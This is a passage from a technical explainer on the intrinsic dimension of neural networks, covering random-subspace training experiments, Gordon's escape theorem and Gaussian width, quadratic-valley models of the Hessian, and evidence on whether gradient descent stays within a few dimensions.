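For the other experiment, Li and colleagues left the MNIST images alone and shuffled the labels of the training set. They used the largest network from their sweep, with 959,610 parameters, which needed 750 dimensions for the real labels. To fit 90% of the 50,000 shuffled labels, it needed 190,000, about 250 times as many. They then repeated the experiment with smaller training sets:

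| Training images with shuffled labels | $d_{90}$ | Trainable numbers per label |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 90,000 | 18.0 |
| 25,000 | 130,000 | 5.2 |
| 50,000 | 190,000 | 3.8 |

The number of dimensions per label falls as the network memorises more labels. Li and colleagues suggest that the network develops machinery shared across many labels, though they call the best interpretation unclear. The table is also consistent with a large fixed number of dimensions plus a roughly constant number per label. Going from 5,000 to 25,000 images takes 40,000 more dimensions, or 2 per additional label, and going from 25,000 to 50,000 takes 60,000 more, or 2.4 per additional label. If this explanation is right, later labels take at least as many dimensions to memorise as earlier ones, and the average falls because the fixed number is spread over more labels. Three data points are too few to tell which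 explanation is correct.

These figures greatly overstate how much information memorisation requires. Recording a random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits, while 3.8 numbers of 32 bits each take about 122 bits.

Intrinsic dimension became a candidate measure of complexity because it was much lower for real labels (750) than for random ones (190,000). Unlike the parameter count, it therefore distinguishes the two cases in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The argument about chance also applies only to the real labels. At 32 bits each, 750 numbers hold 24,000 bits, far fewer than the roughly 166,000 needed to record 50,000 random labels, so a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. A network with 190,000 numbers has ample room to memorise all the labels, so its good fit is not evidence of a pattern.

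Still, real and random labels are opposite extremes, so any reasonable measure of how hard labels are to fit would probably separate them. The experiment does not show that networks with lower intrinsic dimension generalise better when all are trained on real labels.

### Later measurements

Larsen and colleagues repeated the measurements with three convolutional networks of 20,500 to 272,500 parameters on several image datasets. In each case, the probability of success rose sharply from near 0 to near 1 as the dimension increased. The dimension at which this happened was a small fraction of the parameter count, and it was higher when they required a lower loss.

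Some of the smallest values come from physics-informed networks, whose loss measures how well their output satisfies a differential equation, so they need no labelled examples. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* reports that a network of 480 parameters, trained along 10 random directions, reached the same final loss as with ordinary training, under either of two definitions of the loss. The target was a single smooth curve, $u(x) = -2x\sin(2\pi x)$, which may help explain why so few directions were enough. A harder problem, the twisting of an elastic disc, took about 50 directions with a network of 775 parameters. The comparison covers only the final loss, so it provides no evidence about generalisation.

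In other cases the gap between $D$ and the measured dimension is small, particularly when the network is small. The digit classifier of Cheng and colleagues, with 6,634 parameters, needed 14% to 18% of its dimensions, depending on the projection, for half the runs to succeed. Their convolutional network, with 19,466 parameters, needed 16% to 32% on CIFAR-10.

The fractions for their larger networks were much lower, but so were the accuracy targets. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, needed only about 400 to 600 of its 1.8 million dimensions on CIFAR-10 to reach the target set by a reference network that was only 35.55% accurate. For the residual network with 11 million parameters, about 6,000 dimensions were enough at first, but not after Cheng and colleagues trained the reference network better. They tried much larger subspaces in a later comparison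 with more training data and carefully matched settings. With 1,048,576 dimensions, or 9.4% of the total, the network reached 90.33% test accuracy, compared with 89.95% for ordinary training. This was the smallest subspace in that comparison, so fewer dimensions might have been enough.

The materials study compared three architectures with almost the same number of parameters, about 85,000, and found that their intrinsic dimensions differed widely on some tasks and little on others. All three needed about 5% of the dimensions to predict whether a material is a metal, and about 10% to predict its bulk modulus. For formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements, ALIGNN needed 15%, while the other two needed about half or more. For the band gap, which determines how well a material conducts electricity, ALIGNN needed 10% and the other two about half.

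The gap between intrinsic dimension and parameter count can also be small for a pretrained model. In *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024), fine-tuning the language model BART to summarise news articles required between 17 and 67 million dimensions by one measure of quality, while half of the model's dimensions were not enough by another.

The intrinsic dimension can also depend on the amount of training data. Li and colleagues expected the dimension for real labels to level off as a dataset grows, because the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. The materials study's results for formation energy are consistent with this, since the required fraction showed no clear trend between a tenth of the data and all of it. For the band gap, however, an architecture called DimeNet++ needed at most 5% of its dimensions with a tenth of the data,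 about 20% with a quarter, and 40% to 50% with the full set of 153,000 materials. More data also made the reference network more accurate, so the target became stricter with each increase in data.

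## Why can so small a random subspace contain a solution?

A random subspace with less than 1% of the dimensions of the parameter space can contain a solution if the solution set extends far in almost every direction. A point in the subspace then only has to match the solution set in the few directions where the set is thin. For flat solution sets, this follows from elementary linear algebra. Real solution sets are curved and limited in extent, so whether the subspace contains a solution also depends on their size and their distance from the starting point.

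### Flat sets and single points

In three-dimensional space, two random lines almost never meet, but a random line and a random plane almost always do. In $D$ dimensions, random flat sets of dimensions $d$ and $s$ almost always meet if $d + s \ge D$, and almost never do otherwise. This is because an $s$-dimensional flat solution set is defined by $D - s$ linear equations. Substituting $\theta_0 + Pw$ for the parameters turns these into $D - s$ equations in the $d$ unknowns $w$, and random linear equations almost always have a solution when there are at least as many unknowns as equations. This is why the toy problem with ten conditions needed ten random directions.

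The distance from the starting point to the solution set does not matter here. As Larsen and colleagues point out, the random subspace and the solution set both extend infinitely, so they eventually meet if there is even a slight tilt between them.

At the opposite extreme, the target is a single point, which has dimension zero, so only a subspace with all $D$ dimensions is sure to contain it. Cheng and colleagues give the typical distance from the target to the nearest point in a random $d$-dimensional subspace as $\sqrt{1 - d/D}$ times the distance from the starting point. With 1,000 random directions in a million-dimensional space, the factor is 0.9995, so the nearest point is only about 0.05% closer to the target than the starting point. Halving the distance would take 750,000 directions.

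A ball-shaped solution set is not much easier to hit. If the ball has radius $\rho$ and its centre is at distance $R$ from the starting point, a random subspace needs about $D(1 - \rho^2/R^2)$ directions to hit it. For 1,000 directions to be enough in a million dimensions, $\rho$ must be 99.95% of $R$, so the starting point must almost touch the ball. If networks had small, compact solution sets, training in a small random subspace would almost certainly fail.

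### One equation per output

The solution set of a large network can be expected to have a high dimension, because each equation that the training data imposes generally removes only one dimension. Suppose a network with $D$ parameters and a single output has to produce a given number $y_i$ for each of $n$ inputs $x_i$. Each example contributes one equation, $f_\theta(x_i) = y_i$, and the parameter settings that satisfy it form a surface of dimension $D - 1$. Cooper (2018) proves in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that when $D$ is larger than $n$, the $n$ surfaces generally intersect in a smooth set of dimension $D - n$. With $b$ outputs per example, there are $bn$ equations and the dimension is $D - bn$.

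"Generally" means after an arbitrarily small change to the labels, which removes coincidences such as two surfaces that only just touch. The proof also assumes that the outputs vary smoothly with the parameters. This excludes ReLU units, which have a corner at zero, but not smoothed versions of them. The proof does not establish whether the surfaces intersect at all. For one family of smooth activation functions, Cooper shows that the surfaces do intersect if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) conjectures that much narrower networks also have exact solutions.

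The measured intrinsic dimensions are far below this count. The largest fully connected network that Li and colleagues trained on MNIST had 959,610 parameters. Fitting ten exact outputs for each of 50,000 images would impose 500,000 equations, leaving a solution set of dimension 459,610. Yet 750 random directions, fewer than the number of images, were enough for 90% accuracy.

One reason is that classification only requires the output for the correct label to be larger than the other nine, rather than equal to an exact value. Such an inequality leaves the dimension of the solution set unchanged. The 90% threshold also allows the network to get some images wrong.

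The equations also overlap. If two images of a 3 are almost identical, a network that gives the right output for one will almost certainly do so for the other. This overlap shows up in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along each of $D$ perpendicular axes. Cooper shows that at an exact solution with independent equations and one output, $n$ eigenvalues are positive and the other $D - n$ are zero. But some of the positive ones can be tiny. Suppose that the output's gradients at the two images have the same length and a cosine of 0.99 between them. The two squared errors then produce one eigenvalue proportional to 1.99 and another proportional to 0.01, so the two equations make the loss curve sharply in only one direction.

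Shuffling the labels removes much of this overlap, because similar images often end up with different labels. Li and colleagues measured a much higher intrinsic dimension for shuffled labels, 190,000, which fits this account, though they did not test whether overlap explains the difference.

### Gaussian width and Gordon's theorem

For sets that are long in some directions and short in others, Larsen and colleagues replace the dimension with a quantity called Gaussian width. For a set $S$, it is

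$$\omega(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x \in S}\; g \cdot x\Big],$$

where $g$ is a list of $D$ independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. Each draw of $g$ picks a random direction, and the maximum measures how far $S$ reaches in that direction, multiplied by the length of $g$, which is about $\sqrt{D}$.

The squared width $\omega^2$ is about $D$ for the unit sphere in all $D$ dimensions, and about $k$ for the unit sphere of a $k$-dimensional subspace, where only $k$ components of $g$ contribute. A single point has width zero because the positive and negative values of $g \cdot x$ cancel out on average. The squared width behaves like a dimension, but it is also defined for irregular sets and can take values in between.

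Yehoram Gordon proved in 1988 that the squared width tells us when a random subspace will miss a set. Let $S$ be a closed set on the unit sphere, draw a random $d$-dimensional subspace through the centre, and write $k = D - d$. Gordon's escape theorem states that if $k > \omega(S)^2$,

$$\Pr(\text{the subspace misses } S) \;\ge\; 1 - 3.5\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{18}\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt{k+1}} - \omega(S)\right)^{2}\right].$$

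The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives an almost identical version under the theorem's full name, "escape through a mesh".

For example, the theorem shows that in a million dimensions, a random subspace of 1,000 dimensions hits a set with $\omega^2 = 980{,}000$ with a probability of at most 2.2%. If $\omega^2$ is 990,000, the upper limit on the probability is above 1 and therefore uninformative, although 1,000 dimensions is still far below $D - \omega^2 = 10{,}000$. The constants in the theorem are loose, and *Meshes that trap random subspaces* (Stojnic, 2013) describes finding the best ones as an open problem.

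A parameter set is not usually on a sphere, and training does not start at the centre of one. Larsen and colleagues deal with both problems by looking at the solution set from the starting point. They replace each solution $\theta$ with the direction in which it lies,

$$\frac{\theta - \theta_0}{\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert},$$

which is a point on the unit sphere around $\theta_0$. A subspace through $\theta_0$ reaches a solution exactly when it contains one of these directions. With $\omega$ for the width of this set of directions, the threshold training dimension is

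$$d^* = D - \omega^2.$$

For a flat $s$-dimensional solution set, the directions fill half of a sphere in $s + 1$ dimensions. The half-sphere's squared width is about $s$, so the formula agrees with the linear algebra.

The formula also quantifies how much easier inequalities are to satisfy than equations. If a linear model starts on the decision boundary for each of $k$ independent binary examples and only has to classify them correctly, the squared width is about $D - k/2$. A random subspace then needs about $k/2$ dimensions to contain a solution, half as many as for $k$ equations.

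### The jump in success

According to the formula, the threshold should rise when we demand a lower loss, because fewer parameter settings then count as solutions. It should fall when training starts closer to the solution set, because a set of fixed size spans a wider range of directions from a nearby point, so a random subspace through that point is more likely to meet it. The theory also predicts that the probability of meeting the set changes sharply at the threshold.

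Larsen and colleagues observed all three effects. They used two small convolutional networks and a 20-layer residual network on five datasets, though they did not train every network on every dataset: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. For each dimension, they made ten runs with the smaller convolutional network, five with the larger one and three with the residual network. They placed the threshold where all but one of the runs succeeded, or 90%, 80% and 67% of runs respectively. With three runs, the success rate can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, so the smallest network gives the best evidence of a sharp jump.

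Brief ordinary training before drawing the subspace usually helped, but the larger of the two small networks gained no apparent advantage from it on MNIST. Larsen and colleagues suggest that it helps because the early steps bring the network closer to the solution set, but they did not measure the distance. The subspace's location may also matter for other reasons. Fort and Ganguli (2019) report in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* that training in a random subspace can succeed if the subspace crosses a "Goldilocks zone" of higher than average curvature.

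These experiments support the general explanation but do not test the formula's numerical accuracy. Nobody can directly compute the Gaussian width of a real network's solution set, so Larsen and colleagues infer it from the measured threshold. A small threshold then implies a very large width by definition.

They ran a more independent check on their smallest network. They trained the full network, then replaced it with a linear approximation around the solution it had found. The approximation has only one basin, a connected region of low loss around a minimum. When they trained the approximation in random subspaces from the original starting point, its threshold was fairly close to the full network's on both MNIST and FashionMNIST. This suggests that the shape of the loss around one solution accounts for much of the threshold, at least for this small network on two easy tasks.

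### Solution sets with gaps

Gordon's theorem gives conditions under which a subspace misses, but having $D - d$ below $\omega^2$ does not guarantee a hit. For example, a million separate dots covering a sphere have almost the same width as the whole sphere, yet a random plane through the centre will almost certainly pass between them all. Here $D - \omega^2$ is close to zero, but only the full $D$-dimensional space is sure to contain a dot.

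The formula predicts both hits and misses if the set has no gaps of this kind. More precisely, the rays from the starting point to the solutions must form a convex cone, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In *Living on the edge* (2013), Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues prove that the chance of a hit then jumps from near 0 to near 1 as the subspace's dimension passes a threshold within one dimension of $D - \omega^2$. *Gaussian random projections of convex cones* (2022) gives another two-sided version of Gordon's theorem for such cones.

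The jump can be very sharp. A bound that Cheng and colleagues take from this work implies that, for a threshold of 1,000 dimensions, at least 99% of random subspaces with 750 dimensions miss a convex target and at least 99% of those with 1,250 hit it. These figures hold whether the full space has ten thousand dimensions or a billion.

The solution set of a network is not convex. For example, swapping two hidden units with all their weights leaves the network's function unchanged but gives a different point in parameter space, and the midpoint of the two points need not be a solution. Fort and Jastrzebski (2019), in *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, model the low-loss region as many intersecting wedges, each long in most directions and short in a few. A straight line between two solutions on different wedges leaves the low-loss region, although a bent path can stay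 inside it.

For networks, then, $D - \omega^2$ is roughly a lower limit on the threshold. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory guarantees a hit only on the convex hull, the set with its gaps filled in. Cheng and colleagues suggest finding an upper limit by applying the two-sided theorem to any convex part of the solution set, such as a region around one minimum. The rest of the solution set can only make a hit more likely. But if the convex part is small, this upper limit may be far above the real threshold.

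### A quadratic valley

The simplest useful model of a basin is a quadratic valley. If $u_i$ is the distance from the minimum along the $i$-th axis and $\lambda_i$ is the Hessian's eigenvalue for that axis, the loss exceeds its minimum by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \lambda_i u_i^2.$$

The points with an excess loss of at most $\epsilon$ form an ellipsoid whose radius along axis $i$ is $r_i = \sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda_i}$. The ellipsoid is longer in directions where the loss is flatter.

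Suppose that training starts at a distance $R$ from the minimum. Larsen and colleagues show that each axis adds at least about $r_i^2/(R^2 + r_i^2)$ to the squared width of the ellipsoid, as seen from the starting point. Subtracting these contributions from $D$ gives an upper estimate of the threshold,

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left(1 - \frac{r_i^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\lambda_i R^2}{\lambda_i R^2 + 2\epsilon},$$

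which has the same form as some of the measures of effective dimension that researchers calculate from curvature. Each axis counts as a number between 0 and 1. It counts as one half when $\frac{1}{2}\lambda_i R^2 = \epsilon$, that is, when moving a distance $R$ along that axis alone would use up the whole permitted excess.

Take a valley with 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 have an eigenvalue of 10 and the other 9,900 have an eigenvalue of 0.0001. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the estimate depends on the distance as follows:

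| Distance $R$ | From the 100 steep axes | From the 9,900 flat axes | Estimated $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 1.0 | 92 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 198 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 4,950 | 5,050 |

At a distance of 10, each flat axis counts as a hundredth of a dimension, but there are so many of them that together they add as much to the estimate as the steep ones. At a distance of 100, they account for almost the entire estimate. So whether an axis counts as constrained or free depends on how far away training starts and how much excess loss we allow.

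Larsen and colleagues compared their estimate with simulations of two artificial valleys, using ten runs for each setting. In a valley with equal numbers of steep and nearly flat axes, random subspaces began to reach low losses at about $D/2$ dimensions, as expected. Starting closer to the bottom reduced the number of dimensions needed in both valleys. The estimate was most accurate for very small $\epsilon$.

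### What the Hessians of real networks look like

The Hessians of trained networks have something like this division into steep and flat axes. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes the usual pattern as a few isolated large eigenvalues and a large group near zero. Arjevani attributes this to the network being close to a much more symmetric one, whose symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be exactly zero or equal to each other. In classification, Fort and Ganguli describe one high-curvature direction per class.

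*Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that the eight largest eigenvalues for a ten-class classifier range from 20.5 to 828.6, while the remaining eigenvalues have a median of 0.0134.

Such a pattern does not by itself guarantee a low threshold. Suppose the permitted loss $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and training starts at a distance of 9.5 from the solution, about the distance Cheng and colleagues found for their small digit classifier. An eigenvalue of 0.0134 then counts as 0.92 of a dimension in Larsen and colleagues' estimate, almost as much as an eigenvalue of 828.6. An axis counts as less than a tenth of a dimension only if its eigenvalue is below about 0.00012. The number of large eigenvalues is therefore a poor guide to the threshold unless the rest are small enough, given the distance and the permitted loss.

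The valley model also assumes that the network is at a minimum, where no eigenvalue is negative. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) finds very large negative eigenvalues in an OpenAI language model with 120 billion parameters when evaluated on Wikipedia text. The language model is therefore not at a minimum of the loss on that text, although it may have been closer to one on its training data. The measurement used one short sequence length and ten steps of an approximate method.

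### The direction to the solution also matters

Larsen and colleagues' estimate uses the distance to the minimum but ignores its direction. Cheng and colleagues include both. They split the displacement from the starting point to the minimum into components $\Delta_i$ along the axes of the valley. For each $d$, they find the number $\kappa$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa} = d,$$

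and then estimate the lowest excess loss in a random $d$-dimensional subspace as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{2}\lambda_i \Delta_i^2 \cdot \frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i + \kappa}.$$

The factor $\frac{1}{2}\lambda_i \Delta_i^2$ is the initial excess loss along one axis, and the fraction that follows is the share left after training in the subspace. This share is small for steep axes and close to 1 for flat ones. Adding dimensions lowers $\kappa$, which reduces the remaining losses on all axes. The predicted threshold is the smallest $d$ at which their sum is no more than $\epsilon$.

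In the valley with 10,000 dimensions, with the minimum at a distance of 10, the direction makes a large difference:

- If the displacement lies entirely along flat axes, the excess loss at the start is only 0.005. The starting point is already a solution, so the threshold is 0.
- If it is spread evenly over all the axes, the threshold is about 91.
- If it lies entirely along steep axes, the threshold is about 198, the same as the estimate from distance alone.

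A hundred random directions would be enough to cancel the 100 steep components, but 198 are needed because every random direction also moves the network along the flat axes. With 198 directions, cancelling a displacement of 10 along the steep axes moves the network about 100 units along the flat ones, which raises the loss by about 0.5, the maximum increase allowed. With fewer directions, the steps have to be larger, and the movement along the flat axes raises the loss by more than this.

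This suggests another explanation for why brief training helps, which is that it can remove most of the excess loss without bringing the network noticeably closer to the minimum. In the evenly spread case, the excess loss starts at about 5. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 removes all the steep components and leaves the flat ones almost unchanged. The excess loss falls to about 0.005, so no further dimensions are needed. The distance to the minimum falls only from 10 to 9.95, so an estimate based on distance alone would still be about 197 dimensions.

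Cheng and colleagues tested their formula on five artificial valleys, including the one with 128 steep directions described earlier. They first spread the displacement evenly and drew 300 random subspaces for each dimension. The formula's predictions were within 1.1% of the measured dimension, at which half the subspaces contained a solution. Estimates from distance alone were 1.1 to 17.5 times the measured dimension. In one valley, the measured dimension was 13.8, the formula gave 13.9, and distance alone gave 241.3.

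They then varied the direction of the displacement while keeping its length fixed, which changed the measured threshold by up to a factor of 37. Across 30 combinations of direction and valley, the full formula had a median error of 0.45% and a maximum error of 5.36%.

### Predictions for real networks

The formula also worked well for valleys with the curvature of trained networks. Its predictions were within 0.91% of the measured values across three small networks, each with two starting points. Assuming that the displacement was spread evenly worked badly here, because it lay mostly along steep axes. For one digit classifier, that assumption gave about 7 dimensions when 151 were needed.

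However, these tests still used a quadratic approximation of the loss. Cheng and colleagues measured quite different thresholds when they trained the actual networks in random subspaces. The table compares both sets of thresholds for networks that start from random initialisation. All the figures are dimensions at which half the attempts succeed, and the ranges in the last column cover different kinds of projection.

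| Network and data | Predicted | Measured in the quadratic valley | Measured by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier, MNIST | 1,480 | 1,478 | 939–1,195 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 435 | 431 | 3,072–6,144 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 123 | about 400–600 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 91 | 91 | about 3,100–3,300 |

The digit classifier trained successfully with fewer dimensions than predicted from its quadratic valley. This is possible because a real network has many solutions, while the valley describes the loss around only one. The other networks needed between 3 and 37 times as many dimensions as predicted. For the vision transformer, the predictions also rank the two datasets in the wrong order. Differences in the permitted loss, the projection and the optimiser may explain part of the mismatch, so the table does not show the error of the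 quadratic approximation alone.

The vision transformer's quadratic valley is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues calculated only its 512 leading curvature directions and treated all the others as equally curved. These 512 directions contained 0.2% to 6% of the squared displacement. When they tried a few random subspaces with the exact Hessian, none succeeded at the dimension where half should have. They therefore regard the close match in the first two columns as a check that their method is consistent, rather than as evidence about the real network.

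The formula is also hard to use in practice because it requires the curvature at a solution and the displacement towards it, which are unknown before training. For the digit classifier, Cheng and colleagues estimated the curvature and distance from a short preliminary run. Their distance-based rule then gave 2,779 dimensions, about three times the 939 at which half the runs had succeeded with a different projection. Retraining with 2,779 dimensions succeeded every time, so this number was safe but far from the minimum. They also tried starting with a small subspace and adding directions until training succeeded, which required no curvature estimate and reached 2,048 dimensions.

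### One subspace for many tasks

All these results concern one task at a time. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, asks how well a single flat subspace can serve a whole class of tasks. The network and the subspace stay fixed, and only the $d$ coordinates change from one target function to the next. For functions of $p$ variables between 0 and 1 that cannot change too abruptly, the best possible worst-case error is proportional to

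$$\big(D \cdot \min\{d, D\}\big)^{-\alpha/p},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the functions are. The result holds for fully connected ReLU networks with sufficiently many parameters and for $d$ of at least 4. With $\alpha = 1$ and two variables, for example, making the network four times as large halves the error, even if $d$ stays the same.

A fixed number of coordinates can therefore represent every function in the class as accurately as we like if the network is large enough. But the proof relies on storing a long string of binary digits in each coordinate for the network to decode, so the coordinates need unlimited precision. With $b$ bits per coordinate, the worst-case error cannot fall below a limit proportional to $(db)^{-\alpha/p}$, however large the network is. The proof also uses a specially constructed subspace, and it does not show that a random one would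 work as well or that gradient descent could find the right coordinates.

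## Does ordinary training also stay within few dimensions?

The claim that a small random subspace can contain a solution is different from the claim that ordinary training, which can change all $D$ parameters, moves only within a small subspace. Neither claim implies the other. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance to a single target point. Gradient descent then moves in a straight line to the target, so its path has dimension 1. But the intrinsic dimension is $D$, because the solution set is a single point.

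In the toy problem with ten conditions, gradient descent changes all the parameters in a group by the same amount, so its path stays within ten dimensions. This matches the intrinsic dimension, since ten random directions are enough to reach a solution. If we add a small random error to every step, the parameters also drift along the 990 flat directions and the path eventually spans all 1,000 dimensions, but the intrinsic dimension is still ten.

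### The steepest directions

The best-known evidence that ordinary training is low-dimensional comes from Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. For a task with $k$ classes, the Hessian typically has about $k$ eigenvalues much larger than the rest. They measured how much of the gradient $g$ lies in the subspace of these $k$ steepest directions,

$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{top}} \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2},$$

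where $g_{\text{top}}$ is the part of the gradient inside the subspace. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this fraction started small and soon rose close to 1. After about 100 steps the subspace itself changed little, whereas the subspace of the next ten directions kept changing.

For a small enough step, the loss falls in proportion to the squared length of the gradient. A step that uses only $g_{\text{top}}$ should therefore lower the loss by almost as much as a full step. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

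Even slow changes can add up over a whole run. *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training methods that restrict each update to a low-dimensional subspace but choose a new one in every round. The run as a whole can therefore move outside any single subspace, as it does when Gressmann and colleagues redraw their random directions.

The gradient is also nearly as concentrated when the labels are random. Gur-Ari and colleagues used an indicator that takes less computation, the cosine of the angle between the gradient $g$ and $Hg$, where $H$ is the Hessian. They estimate that this cosine would be about 0.87 for a random vector within the steepest directions and far lower for one in the full space. For fully connected networks on MNIST, it was 0.96 to 0.97 with real labels and 0.86 with random ones. So even if training did stay within about ten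 dimensions, that number would not distinguish a network that learns a rule from one that memorises.

### Training without the steepest directions

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the conclusion directly. They trained three networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 1,000 sentences from film reviews.

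Once the gradient lay almost entirely in the $k$ steepest directions, they restricted each update to those directions, which they recalculated at every step. The loss stopped falling and, in the long run, slowly rose. When they instead removed the $k$ steepest directions from each update, the loss fell as well as it did with ordinary training, even though this discarded most of the update. The convolutional network was only about 53% accurate on its training images when they made the switch, so it still had plenty to learn.

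Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss of two parameters that forms a steep-sided valley,

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1000x^2 + y^2\right).$$

At $x = 0.01$ and $y = 0.5$, the gradient is $(10, 0.5)$, which points almost exactly along the steep $x$ direction. But $x$ contributes only 0.05 to the loss and $y$ contributes 0.125, so moving along $x$ alone can't bring the loss below 0.125. Random batches keep pushing $x$ away from zero, so the gradient continues to point across the valley. Lasting progress comes from moving along the valley floor.

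Further experiments support this account. When Song and colleagues switched from random batches to the full training set, the gradient immediately stopped concentrating in the steepest directions, and it concentrated there again when they switched back. Yet with small learning rates, training on random batches and training on the full set followed nearly the same path. With a large learning rate, training on the full set also bounced across the valley. The gradient again concentrated in the steepest directions, and training restricted to those directions again failed, as it did with momentum and with Adam.

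*There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) had already reported that the remaining directions, rather than the steepest ones, account for the learning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) found the same and also tried leaving out the steepest directions from the start of training. This often matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SGD, but training frequently diverged at larger learning rates. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives when a single restricted update lowers the expected loss, which depends on the step size as well as the direction.

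These experiments are evidence against the idea that learning happens in the $k$ steepest directions, but they do not show that learning needs many dimensions. The useful movement could still occupy only a few of the other $D - k$ directions, just as it occupies only one in the two-parameter valley.

### Subspaces built from a finished run

Larsen and colleagues used a finished training run to find small subspaces in which training succeeds. They trained the full network, recorded its path and calculated the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the path varied most. They then retrained from the same starting point using only the first $d$ of these directions. Depending on the dataset and architecture, 20 to 60 dimensions were enough to match the full run, far fewer than with random directions. The runs lasted only three to five passes through the data, so longer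 training might need more dimensions.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy jumped at about ten dimensions. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the training path bounces back and forth along the steepest directions, which makes them prominent among the principal components even though little learning happens along them. This explanation agrees with Song and colleagues' result.

It is unsurprising that a subspace chosen in this way can contain a solution. A single dimension is enough for any run, even on random labels, because the straight line from the starting point to the end of the run passes through the trained network. It is also common for a few principal components to describe most of a path. The first ten capture about 94% of the variance of a long random walk in a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps. The more informative result is that the optimiser can succeed again when restricted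 to so few directions.

The figure of 20 to 60 also leaves out the information needed to describe the directions. Reconstructing the network requires its $d$ coordinates and a basis, which is a $D \times d$ matrix. For Larsen and colleagues' residual network, with about 272,500 parameters, a basis of 20 directions contains 5.45 million numbers, twenty times as many as the network has parameters.

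A random basis need not be written out, because a seed regenerates it. If Li and colleagues had chosen the 750 directions for their digit-recognising network from a finished training run, writing out the basis alone would have taken about 149 million numbers. Repeating the run would also regenerate such a basis, but only for someone who already has the labelled training data.

The argument about chance also fails, since it only applies to directions fixed in advance. If the data can determine the directions, the search could return any network, because a line connects the starting point to every network. The steepest directions of the Hessian aren't fixed in advance either, because they depend on the training data and change as the parameters move.

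### How much of the parameter space does training use?

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, counted dimensions in another way. They calculated how small changes to the starting parameters would affect the trained parameters, for a network of 4,810 parameters trained on small images of digits. Along about 3,000 directions, a change made before training remained almost exactly the same size afterwards. Changes along these directions had virtually no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary digits, so training did little to alter them.

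That leaves about 1,800 directions, or 38% of the total, that training affects. This is much larger than 20 or 60, but training does not need all of them. When Belrose and Scherlis restricted training to directions in which it shrinks an initial change, about 300 were enough. Training restricted to the unaffected directions made no progress.

The unaffected directions were similar across random starting points, and also when the training labels were shuffled, but they almost vanished when white noise replaced the images. This measure therefore depends mainly on the structure of the inputs, whereas intrinsic dimension rises steeply when the labels are shuffled. Belrose and Scherlis warn that different definitions of the dimension of training can give different results.

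### Different networks with similar predictions

Networks can also be compared by their predictions instead of their parameters. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, regularisation, data augmentation and starting weights. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 models.

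They described each model by the probabilities it assigned to the ten classes for all 50,000 training images. Since the ten probabilities for an image add up to 1, each description has 450,000 independent numbers. They then looked for a low-dimensional map that preserved the distances between models. By their measure, three dimensions preserved 76% of this structure and 50 preserved 98%. For predictions on test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. Even networks that had first fitted random labels soon joined the same path as the others when they trained on the real labels.

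The small dimensions that Mao and colleagues found are dimensions of prediction space, not parameter space. Networks with different architectures do not share a parameter space. We therefore cannot infer from these dimensions how many constraints a network's parameters must satisfy.

Low-dimensional training paths do not indicate good generalisation either. The fully connected networks had a median test error of 39.7% and the large residual networks 9.6%, yet both groups' predictions on the training images followed the same low-dimensional surface.

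A follow-up paper, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), attributes the low-dimensional surface to the task. Networks are flexible enough to fit random labels, so a lack of flexibility cannot explain why their predictions vary in so few ways. Linear models, which cannot fit the training data perfectly, trace a similar surface. In real images, text and sound, a few directions account for most of the variation between inputs. For linear regression, the paper shows that training paths have fewer effective dimensions when more of the variation lies in those few directions, when the starting weights are small compared with the target weights, and when training takes fewer steps.

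### One weight subspace for many models

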